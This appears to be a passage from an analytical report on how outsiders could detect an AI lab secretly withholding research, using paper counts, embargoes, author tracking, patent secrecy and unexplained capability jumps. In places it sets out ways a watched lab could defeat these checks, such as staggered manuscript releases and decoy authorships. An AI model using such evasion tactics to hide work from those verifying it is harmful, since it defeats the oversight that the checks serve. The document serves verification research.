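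These figures put a rough limit on how much suspicion a company's silence can justify. Suppose every company with a secret project published nothing. More than half of the American companies have published nothing anyway, so the likelihood ratio of silence would be less than 2. If Birch initially saw a 5% chance that an American company had a secret project, its silence could raise this to 9.5% at most. Nearly two thirds of the 40 Chinese companies had published papers, so the ratio for them could be almost 3, which would raise the same 5% estimate to about 13%. Many of these companies sell applications and do little research, so Birch would do better to compare a frontier lab with other frontier labs, but there are too few of those to give a reliable percentage.

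Chinese companies seem more open by this measure, but the team counted only papers. A company can count as unpublished even if it explains its methods in blog posts or releases its code or its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The results also depend on whether the count includes preprints, which authors post without peer review. 网易 reported that 90.6% of Anthropic's citations went to preprints, while OpenAI and the Chinese company Megvii relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers. An analyst who searched only journals and conference proceedings would miss most of Anthropic's influential work, and might mistake a move from conferences to preprints for a halt in research.

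### Disclosure about the models themselves

A different measure reverses the comparison between the two countries. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores leading developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, their models, and how people use them. American companies scored higher on average than the others, although two of them, xAI and Midjourney, had the lowest scores, at 14 each. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two Chinese companies in the index, scored 32 and 26 even though both release their models' weights. The American companies led mainly because they disclosed more about the use of their products and its effects, information that would not help a rival looking for a hidden research result.

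The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the set of companies changed. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and did badly. Without them the average would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The researchers also made several indicators stricter in 2025, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. Treating the whole fall as increased secrecy would be the same mistake as counting papers without checking whether the database has changed.

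Some of the decline was probably real. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while IBM and Writer raised theirs considerably under the same stricter rules. Companies also became less willing to help the researchers, with 74% of those contacted agreeing to report on their own transparency in 2024 and only 30% in 2025. Mistral was among those that stopped, so its lower score may partly reflect information the researchers could not find without its help.

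Stanford CRFM found that six of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. When a company doesn't disclose even its model's size, the lack of a paper on how it trained that model is to be expected, so it is little help in detecting a withheld discovery.

A drop in publications is therefore weaker evidence of a secret project in a field where many labs stop publishing for business reasons. Suppose a lab with a secret project stops publishing on the topic 60% of the time, and Birch starts with a 5% estimate that Alder has such a project. If labs without secret projects abruptly stop publishing on only 3% of their topics in a year, the likelihood ratio is 20 and Birch's estimate rises to 51%. If commercial caution makes them stop on 30% of their topics, the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises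 only to 9.5%.

### The Google DeepMind embargo

Even a deliberate policy can leave little trace in the publication record. Outsiders learned of Google DeepMind's six-month publication embargo from researchers who spoke to the press, and would have found it difficult to detect by counting papers.

Suppose that Alder, which normally publishes 10 papers a quarter on a topic, puts all of them under a six-month embargo. It publishes nothing for two quarters, which would be hard to miss. In the third quarter the first delayed papers come out, and the count returns to 10 and stays there, even though every paper is now six months late. An analyst might conclude that the lab had been busy for half a year and then gone back to normal. The embargo changes the count only when it begins and, if it is lifted, when two quarters' worth of extra papers would come out at once.

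An embargo on selected papers is even harder to detect. If Alder considers 3 of the 10 papers strategic, it publishes about 7 in each of the first two quarters. A lab that hadn't changed its policy would publish 14 or fewer over two quarters about one time in ten, so Birch would have no good reason to suspect a new policy. Birch might learn more from reading the papers than from counting them, because authors sometimes mention when they ran an experiment, or compare their method only with models that were already out of date when the paper appeared.

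The delay also makes every other change harder to detect in time. If Alder embargoes all its papers on the topic and then, one January, permanently stops releasing new results, papers from the previous six months will keep appearing until June. The first empty quarter ends in September, nine months after the change. If Birch waits for a full year of low counts, it will wait until the following June, and Alder will have had 18 months to use what it withheld.

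Google had not promised to publish promptly. But a lab that wanted to break a promise to share its research could adopt the same policy and call it a commercial decision. Outsiders could not tell from the lab's published papers whether that was the real reason.

### Missing names

Following named researchers can reveal more than counting a lab's papers. If Alder closes a project, its members usually publish on another topic or move to another company. If Alder moves them to secret work, they may stay on its staff but stop publishing altogether. Following researchers helps most with a promise to stop the research, because Birch can ask what the people who used to write on the forbidden topic are doing now.

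Moodie and colleagues recommended something similar for biologists. Their last indicator concerns scientists' professional contacts, including which meetings they attend and which specialists they seek out. They advised analysts to look for groups of scientists who would normally be in touch with colleagues abroad but are not, because such a group may be avoiding conferences to keep its research secret.

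The list of people to watch at an AI company may be short. In the Stanford study, OpenAI and Megvii each had more than a hundred authors, but only eight people at each had written five or more papers. Among the 132 most cited papers, 27 prolific authors accounted for almost 40% of the authorships. Of the nearly 2,000 authors, 38% also listed an affiliation with a university or research institute. If one of these researchers stops appearing on the company's papers but keeps publishing from the other institution, secret work is less likely to be the reason.

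When so few people write so many of the papers, one resignation can produce a large drop in a lab's count, so job moves are among the first things to check. Suppose two authors who contributed to 6 of the 10 papers Alder publishes each quarter have left for a startup. Alder's expected output falls to about 4 papers, and the chance of 2 or fewer rises from 0.3% to 24%, which makes such a drop unremarkable. The startup might be doing secret work of its own, but that is a separate question from whether Alder is withholding research.

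An individual's publication record is much noisier than a group's. A researcher who averages two papers a year has a 14% chance of publishing none in a given year, so in a lab with 100 such researchers, about 14 will publish nothing each year by luck alone. An analyst who searches those 14 for people whose skills would fit together in a secret project will probably find some. It would be safer to list the researchers such a project would need first, and then check whether they have stopped publishing.

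Several people stopping publication at about the same time is more suspicious than one person stopping, but only if they used to work separately. If eight authors always write together, one abandoned paper may explain why they all stopped. It is harder to think of one innocent reason for eight people to stop within a few months if they worked on different topics with different colleagues. Promotion to management, parental leave and boredom with academic publishing could each explain one or two. A new company rule against publishing could explain all eight, but then their colleagues should have stopped as well.

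A lab that knows it is being watched can defeat most of these checks with little effort. If Alder saves up 20 harmless manuscripts, it can stop publishing new work on the topic for six months and release 10 of them each quarter. It can also ask each member of a secret team to put their name on one harmless paper a year and give an occasional talk. But Alder cannot change the papers it published before anyone was counting, so they are Birch's most dependable baseline. They also give Birch a list of people an inspector might later ask to meet.

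## Patent filings and patent secrecy

A lab that stops publishing papers may still apply for patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years after filing. In return, the owner must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) therefore treats patent filings as the world's largest open-source intelligence database. Birch could search these filings for research that Alder has withheld, but it would have to wait, and Alder has several ways to keep an invention out of them.

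### From invention to publication

Suppose Alder's researchers discover a training method in March 2026 and its lawyers file a patent application in June. The patent office keeps the application confidential at first. The American, Chinese and European offices normally publish applications 18 months after the earliest filing date, so this one would be published in December 2027. Alder can't delay publication by first filing a provisional application, a cheaper American filing that reserves a date for up to a year, because the 18 months would run from the provisional filing.

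Birch would therefore read about the method 21 months after its discovery, which is a long time in AI. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold between the filing and the publication. Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, which would be before anyone outside Alder could read the application.

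The larger problem with patents as an indicator is that labs don't have to apply for them, so discovery of a secret project is far from certain. The delay matters less. In the earlier example of two labs, if Birch were certain to discover Alder's secret project but took two years instead of one, Alder could still resist a yearly temptation of 4.3, down from 9.

An application may also reveal less than the law intends. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, cites legal scholars who argue that attorneys write patents broadly and disclose as little as they can. But a CEPR article found that patenting and research spending rose after the United States began to publish applications sooner, which suggests that companies do learn from one another's filings. To be sure what Alder had found, Birch would need to reproduce a training method, which is harder than learning something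 useful from a filing.

### How an invention stays out of view

Alder's simplest choice is to file nothing and keep the method as a trade secret. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce, because the owner can't see which methods a rival uses inside its data centers. If Alder filed, it would reveal the method to Birch and might never find out whether Birch used it. If Alder keeps the method secret, Birch may invent the same method and patent it. American law reduces that risk, because in many cases a company that was already using an invention commercially can keep using it.

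Alder can also ask the US patent office not to publish its application. It must ask when it files, and certify that it has not sought and will not seek a patent on the invention in any country that publishes applications after 18 months. The application then stays confidential until the office grants a patent. Squires (2026), the office's director, put the average time to a final outcome at 27.9 months. If Alder abandons the application or the office rejects it, outsiders never see it.

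Governments can also impose secrecy. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must issue a secrecy order if the head of a government agency decides that publication would harm national security. The order forbids publication and delays the grant while it is in force. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), the office also holds back any international application for the same invention. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, explains that each order lasts a year but agencies can renew it indefinitely, and that an inventor who publishes anyway risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

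The table shows when outsiders could first read about a method that Alder files in June 2026.

| What happens | First public description |
|---|---|
| Alder pays for fast examination and gets a patent in ten months | April 2027 |
| The office publishes on the normal schedule | December 2027 |
| Alder asks for no publication and gets a patent after an average wait | About October 2028 |
| Alder asks for no publication and later gives up | Never |
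| The government imposes a secrecy order | After it lifts the order, if it ever does |

The number of secrecy orders in force rose from 5,792 at the end of September 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists, to 6,543 in February 2026, according to Hansen. About two fifths of the increase came in the 2024 fiscal year. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures, lists 125 new orders in the 2023 fiscal year and 356 in 2024. The 2024 total is only about one order for every 1,300 applications. The Navy asked for 168 of that year's orders, the Air Force for 113, and the NSA, which deals with codes, for 2.

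A foreign analyst can read these totals but can't see what the inventions are. The near tripling in 2024 might reflect new weapons, a backlog or a stricter policy, and the government doesn't publish its current criteria. Few of the orders are likely to concern frontier labs' own research. None of the 2024 orders were imposed on private inventors (those who were not government employees or contractors), and Hansen counted only 18 such orders in 2025.

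China and European countries have similar powers. Anyone who makes an invention in China must ask the government for a confidentiality review before seeking a patent abroad, and a separate office handles defense patents, which stay secret. In Europe, national governments decide whether to keep an application secret. Britain, France and Germany can each forbid publication on security grounds, and a member state does not forward a secret application to the European Patent Office. Unlike the American office, the European and Chinese offices do not let applicants request that an application not be published, but an applicant can prevent publication by withdrawing the application early enough.

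### Szilard's patent and the wartime program

In 1934 Leo Szilard, who later tried to keep fission research unpublished, applied for a British patent that described a nuclear chain reaction. To keep the patent secret under the law of the time, he had to assign it to a military department. The War Office saw no reason to take it, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936, and the patent office did not publish it until 1949.

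When Szilard's patent became secret, fission was still undiscovered, Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and the Admiralty had no project to build a nuclear weapon. A foreign spy who learned of the patent might still have assumed that Britain was developing one. A secret patent shows that somebody thought an idea was dangerous, but it doesn't show whether anybody was working on it.

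The United States used patent secrecy on a much larger scale during the Second World War. Gross studied the wartime program, which began in July 1940. Patent examiners sent applications related to defense to a special office, where specialists from four agencies reviewed them. If any one of the four recommended secrecy, the patent office ordered it. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25. In fields such as radar and cryptography, the orders covered more than half of new applications at the height of the war. The patent office canceled nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945, leaving fewer than 800 in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

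Gross used government archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He compared these with other patents of the same type and year, including about 13,000 that officials had reviewed but not made secret.

To find out whether the secrets had leaked, Gross looked for words that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945. He found 1,143, counting related forms of a word as one, and nearly 100 of them came from secret patents. He then measured how often these words appeared each year in other patents and in millions of books that Google had scanned. Until 1945, authors used the words from secret patents no more than those from other patents. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped and stayed high, and Gross concluded that the secrecy had been effective.

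This is good evidence that the subjects stayed out of general discussion, but weaker evidence that foreign specialists knew nothing about them. An earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), shows that radar, penicillin, antibiotics and fission were all rarely mentioned in books until the war ended. Yet physicists everywhere had been reading about fission since early 1939, so a word can be rare in books even when experts know the subject well. Military censorship and the classification of government research also helped keep these subjects quiet, and the study can't separate their effects from those of the secrecy orders.

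An enemy analyst would have had trouble spotting the missing patents. Patent applications of all kinds fell by almost half by 1943, as companies turned to war production. At the time, the patent office published an invention only when it granted the patent, which normally took about two and a half years. Much of the gap in radar patents would therefore have appeared only when the war was nearly over.

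The program also hindered some later research. Because the orders ended together, inventors who had applied early in the war were kept under secrecy the longest, and Gross used this to measure how secrecy affected later research. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940. The contractors' patents showed no such difference, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share their inventions. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, also found far fewer follow-on inventions when the government had imposed secrecy under the 1951 act.

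Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross could not be certain whether they had stopped inventing or had switched to trade secrets. He leaned toward the first explanation because small companies reacted most, and he would have expected large ones to change their legal strategy more quickly. If frontier labs stopped filing in response to secrecy orders, Birch would have even fewer applications to read.

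### Who files AI patents

Large technology and electronics companies file most AI patents. *Inventing AI*, an analysis by the patent data company IFI Claims, ranks Samsung first worldwide in 2025 with 2,162 applications, followed by Huawei with 1,822 and Google with 1,672. Frontier labs other than Google file few. Digital Science's *IFI CLAIMS* counts 27 US applications from OpenAI that year, 7 from Anthropic and none from xAI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had no patents on its technology in any country.

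Even these small numbers are uncertain. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reported the data in July 2026, when most applications filed after January 2025 were still confidential. A count for 2025 therefore either uses publication dates or is incomplete. Counts for earlier years also differ between databases. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, lists no AI patent applications from Anthropic for 2014 to 2024, while the patent research firm GreyB lists eight in 2024 alone.

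Published patent applications contain little about how the labs train their best models. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* found that OpenAI's published patents cover products, agents, memory and infrastructure, but not the underlying model. PatentVest attributes this partly to trade secrecy and partly to the fact that OpenAI had already published some of the science. Even a patent on a method may add little to what is already public. In March 2024 OpenAI received a US patent on generating images from text, but its researchers had described the approach in a paper almost two years earlier.

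OpenAI may have filed other applications that the public cannot see. In August 2024, all of its published applications were American, according to The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024). A company that files only in the United States can ask the patent office not to publish its applications, so the number published is only a minimum for the number filed.

National totals are even less useful for finding secret work. Stanford HAI reported that China leads in AI patents granted, while American patents have more impact. These totals measure how much companies choose to patent, and DeepSeek shows that a company can build an important model without adding to them. The totals also wouldn't drop noticeably if one project went secret and stopped filing its usual 50 applications a year. If a country's companies filed 50,000 AI applications a year, and the applications were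 independent of one another, chance alone would typically move the total by more than 200 from its average.

### What a filing, a missing filing or a sudden change can show

A published application can be very strong evidence. Suppose Alder promised in January 2026 to stop research on training hackers, and Birch reads an application on that subject dated June 2026. The application names the inventors and shows that they had the idea by June. Alder could still say that they had it before the promise, or that they never tested it, since an inventor can patent an idea without building anything. If Alder had promised to share its results, the date would show how long it had withheld this one. If it had promised to withhold dangerous results, publication of the application would itself break the promise.

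But few defectors would incriminate themselves this way. If one in 50 did so in a given year, the annual detection rate would be 2%. Even with no false alarms and no delay, Alder could then resist a temptation worth at most about two months of compliance.

A missing patent application is almost worthless as evidence, for the same reason that a secretive lab's silence is. If 95% of labs with a particular secret method would not patent it, finding no application lowers Birch's estimate that a lab has the method only from 10% to 9.5%. Frequent filings also give Birch little reassurance, because a lab can patent its products and keep its training methods secret.

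Birch can learn more from a sudden change in filing, but mostly about business. OpenAI appears to have patents from before 2022, but according to PatentVest they all came with its acquisitions of two startups, Rain and Rockset. A company may also file more because it expects lawsuits or licensing talks. An apparent fall is often due only to the publication delay, and GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* warns that this affects the latest years in its figures. Numbers this small also vary by chance. A company that averages seven applications a year will file two or fewer in about 3% of years.

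Changes in the number of filings are more informative for companies that patent heavily, such as chipmakers. If a company that usually files 100 applications a year on connecting AI chips files only 60, while its competitors continue as before, the drop is probably not due to chance. The company may have abandoned the technology, started to treat it as a trade secret or come under a government secrecy order. Birch could check whether the inventors' names still appear on other applications, as it can with papers' authors, but the newest applications it could read would normally be 18 months old.

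## Capability jumps as evidence of unpublished methods

Even if Alder leaves a training method out of its papers and patents, using the method can reveal that it exists. If Alder releases a model that is better than its computing power and the published methods can explain, Birch may suspect that Alder has an unpublished method. But nobody knows exactly how good a model built with that computing power and those methods should be, so Birch can easily mistake ordinary progress for a secret discovery, or miss a real one.

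### Working out the unexplained remainder

Birch estimates how much computing power Alder used to train the model, then predicts how well the model should perform if Alder used only known methods. It tests the model and compares the result with the prediction. Birch attributes any difference it can't explain to something Alder has not disclosed.

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much computing power they save. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, defines software progress as a reduction in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. A method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computing power is a 10-fold gain.

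Suppose Birch tests Alder's new model and concludes that Alder would have needed 60 times as much computing power as it used a year ago to build the model with its methods from that time. Birch estimates that Alder actually used 3 times as much. The remaining factor of 20 must come from better methods or data. To find out how much of that gain is unusual, Birch divides it by the gain a lab would ordinarily make in a year.

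| Ordinary gain in a year | Unexplained remainder | What Birch would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.7 | Alder has probably found something important |
| 10-fold | 2 | Alder may have a small lead, or Birch's estimates may be slightly off |
| 20-fold | 1 | There is nothing to explain |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | Alder is falling behind |

Published estimates of the ordinary gain cover this whole range, so the same model could be evidence of a secret breakthrough or of a year of mediocre progress, depending on which estimate one uses.

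Birch could also be wrong about the computing power. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people often overestimated how much the company used. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports him as saying that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many far fewer. If Birch overestimated the computing power used in Alder's latest training run by a factor of five, the true gain from methods and data would be 100-fold, and Birch would have missed most of it.

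### How fast methods ordinarily improve

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates of yearly efficiency gains. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them, and estimated a gain of about 3-fold after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

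*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure than the usual estimate of 3-fold a year. The usual estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers mainly the first stage of training, while the newer analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the computing power needed to reach that level fell, using only models that needed less than any before them. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

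These rates describe how quickly labs can catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching a new one. A lab that is catching up can train its model on the answers of a better model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. If a small lab suddenly improves, it may have distilled a rival's model without discovering anything.

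Epoch AI found estimates of yearly gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The best guess in its newsletter was 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The data are poor because labs rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and analysts often have only a handful of models at each level. One such analysis implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year.

Some statistical estimates also assume that every lab has equally good methods and data at any given time. This is awkward for Birch because it rules out the advantage Birch is looking for. Epoch AI reports a critic's argument that dropping the assumption could cut one estimated rate by a factor of up to nine.

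*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) takes another approach and measures only what is public. Patel and Han trained small models with the published techniques and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these make about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Much of the difference between 1.9-fold and Epoch AI's 10-fold probably has causes other than what the labs are hiding. Patel and Han left out the later stages of training, and their largest models used less than a millionth of the computing power of a frontier model.

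Some methods work much better in large models, so a lab can produce a surprising jump by using a published method at a larger scale than anyone has tried before. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that barely improves the efficiency of a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Epoch AI describes a real comparison in which the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6-fold to 26-fold when researchers used 30 times as much computing power.

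With so much uncertainty, Birch could miss even a very valuable discovery. In the next table, Birch raises an alarm only if ordinary progress would produce such a large gain at most 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that Birch's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that it knows the computing power exactly. The last row shows what Birch could do with much better data.

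| Birch's estimate of ordinary progress in a year (80% range) | Gain that raises an alarm | Chance of catching a hidden 2-fold gain | Chance of catching a hidden 3-fold gain | Chance of catching a hidden 10-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold (2 to 200) | 380-fold | 10% | 15% | 36% |
| 10-fold (2 to 50) | 79-fold | 14% | 22% | 57% |
| 10-fold (5 to 20) | 24-fold | 36% | 65% | Over 99% |

Alder's method for training hackers cuts the computing power needed by 90%, a 10-fold gain. Using Epoch AI's range, Birch would detect it 57% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11. If Birch initially put the probability that Alder had such a method at 5%, an alarm would raise it to 38%. A method that only halved the computing power needed would usually go unnoticed, though it could still be worth a great deal of money to Alder.

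Birch can narrow the range by comparing Alder with other labs in the same year, because faster progress across the industry should show up in all of them. But this comparison won't reveal a method that every lab secretly uses.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Birch can be more confident when a jump is sudden and very large, as when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which some employees thought might be a breakthrough, but outsiders had nothing to test. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it withheld the details of the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

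Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's models gained only about 3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 128.9. A month later o1-preview scored 135.2, and in December the full o1 scored 142.3. The margins of error for GPT-4o and o1-preview overlapped, so a cautious rival might have waited for more evidence. The margins for GPT-4o and the full o1 did not overlap.

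OpenAI had already announced the general approach, so the jump mainly showed that it worked, which was useful to competitors. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.3, and published its weights and an account of its training. DeepSeek had shown an early version in November, so its researchers may already have been working on similar ideas when o1-preview came out, but o1 gave them good reason to think the effort would succeed.

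If a lab withholds a dangerous method but sells a model trained with it, competitors can learn from the model that the method exists. They may then find it for themselves, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models.

### OpenAI's loss figures in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models as part of an argument for common safety limits, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to look for a jump in a lab's internal data. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code.

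For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They left out one unreleased model and fitted two straight lines to the other 12. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR put the speed-up at between 4-fold and 10-fold, depending on how one fits the trend.

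GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. That improvement would have taken six and a half years at the earlier rate, but would take 11 months at the later rate.

The speed-up is surprising because loss normally falls more slowly as models improve. A common formula is

L = E + A/C^α,

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same percentage every year. If that part is 0.5 and shrinks by 10% a year, the loss falls by 0.05 in the first year but only 0.045 in the second. To fall seven times as fast, it needs much faster growth in computing power, better methods or better data, unless something is wrong with the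 measurements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses several possible problems with the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledged that the sample of code was small. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the result. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o. If the figures don't correct for this, they may understate progress before 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. But the change came almost two years before the break, so it is unlikely to have caused the rapid fall that followed.

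A LessWrong user called gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the jump needed no new discovery. gw noted that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw's explanation was that once OpenAI had fixed pretraining, it could apply all that research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit before. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were probably five or six months apart, which left time for another large training run. gw did not claim to know that this was the cause, but called it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticized METR for leaving it out.

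This explanation fits the public facts well, but it doesn't rule out unpublished methods, since two years of research inside OpenAI would presumably produce many. The explanation does cast doubt on the idea that OpenAI discovered something remarkable in February 2026, because ordinary findings that accumulate steadily can look like a sudden breakthrough if a lab puts them all into one model.

### A jump on one measure and not on another

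A rival that tested OpenAI's released models would not have seen this jump. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) changed pace at that time. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's record-setting models rose by about 15 points a year from August to December 2025, and at about the same rate from then until March 2026.

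Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss and capability can diverge because labs measure loss before the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, yet 机器之心 reports that it scored only 137. A rival that tracked only loss would have missed the reasoning models, the biggest advance of their time.

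In a research note on December 5, 2026, Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggested why the two kinds of measure disagreed. A model can improve by predicting text better, which lowers its loss, or by making better use of a long answer, for instance by reasoning through more steps. The capability indices reflect both kinds of improvement because models can write at length when tested. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

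Suppose that OpenAI's models gain 15 points a year on an index. In 2025, 12 points come from better reasoning and 3 from better prediction. In 2026, 5 come from reasoning and 10 from prediction. The index rises at the same speed in both years, even though the contribution from prediction more than triples. This is only a hypothesis, and METR's notes go through less review than its full reports. But if it is right, a lab could make large discoveries in pretraining without any unusual change in its public test scores.

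### One method adopted at different times

Anthropic published its loss figures on December 4, and they also show faster progress in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks the speedup is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been almost flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's loss as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a fall of about 0.027 a year. From April to November 2026, counting the company's best unreleased model, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year.

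METR had already investigated whether Anthropic was speeding up. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems helping with the research.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have sped up once, when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic more than a year behind. Epoch AI's data show the best ECI scores rising almost twice as fast after April 2024, but nostalgebraist pointed out that this was mainly because OpenAI had sped up. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025,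 when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

The first half of this argument has good support. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task.

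The evidence for Anthropic is more mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had the same loss as its predecessor but scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI, so Anthropic was probably getting large gains from reinforcement learning months before the change in late 2025. Reinforcement learning also can't directly explain why the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models fell faster in 2026, because labs measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins. Delayed adoption of one method may account for part of the speed-up, but probably not all of it.

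Other critics questioned how much of the increase came from AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic would have bought more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. If AI doubled effective labor alone, progress would be only 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the computing power as well would make it twice as fast. By this reckoning, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR estimated 80%.

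In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in several ways. The same scores fitted a steady acceleration fairly well, but also fitted a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller increase in the rate of improvement. dprkay listed hiring, more reinforcement learning and random error as other possible influences.

METR had far better access than a rival would, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. dprkay noticed a remark in the report by an Anthropic researcher who favored a "redacted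 non-AI factor" as the explanation. Readers can tell that at least one insider thinks there is another cause, but they can't find out what it is.

If nostalgebraist is right, a rival watching Anthropic in late 2025 could have mistaken the adoption of a known approach for a secret discovery. OpenAI had used such an approach for more than a year, and DeepSeek had published one. So Birch should compare Alder's new model with what other labs can already do as well as Alder's earlier models.

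### Ciphers, malware and a secret that left no trace

In older cases from cryptography, outsiders eventually learned what governments had been withholding. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. The NSA had advised IBM, and the designers didn't explain how they had chosen certain tables inside the cipher. Some critics suspected the NSA of planting a secret weakness.

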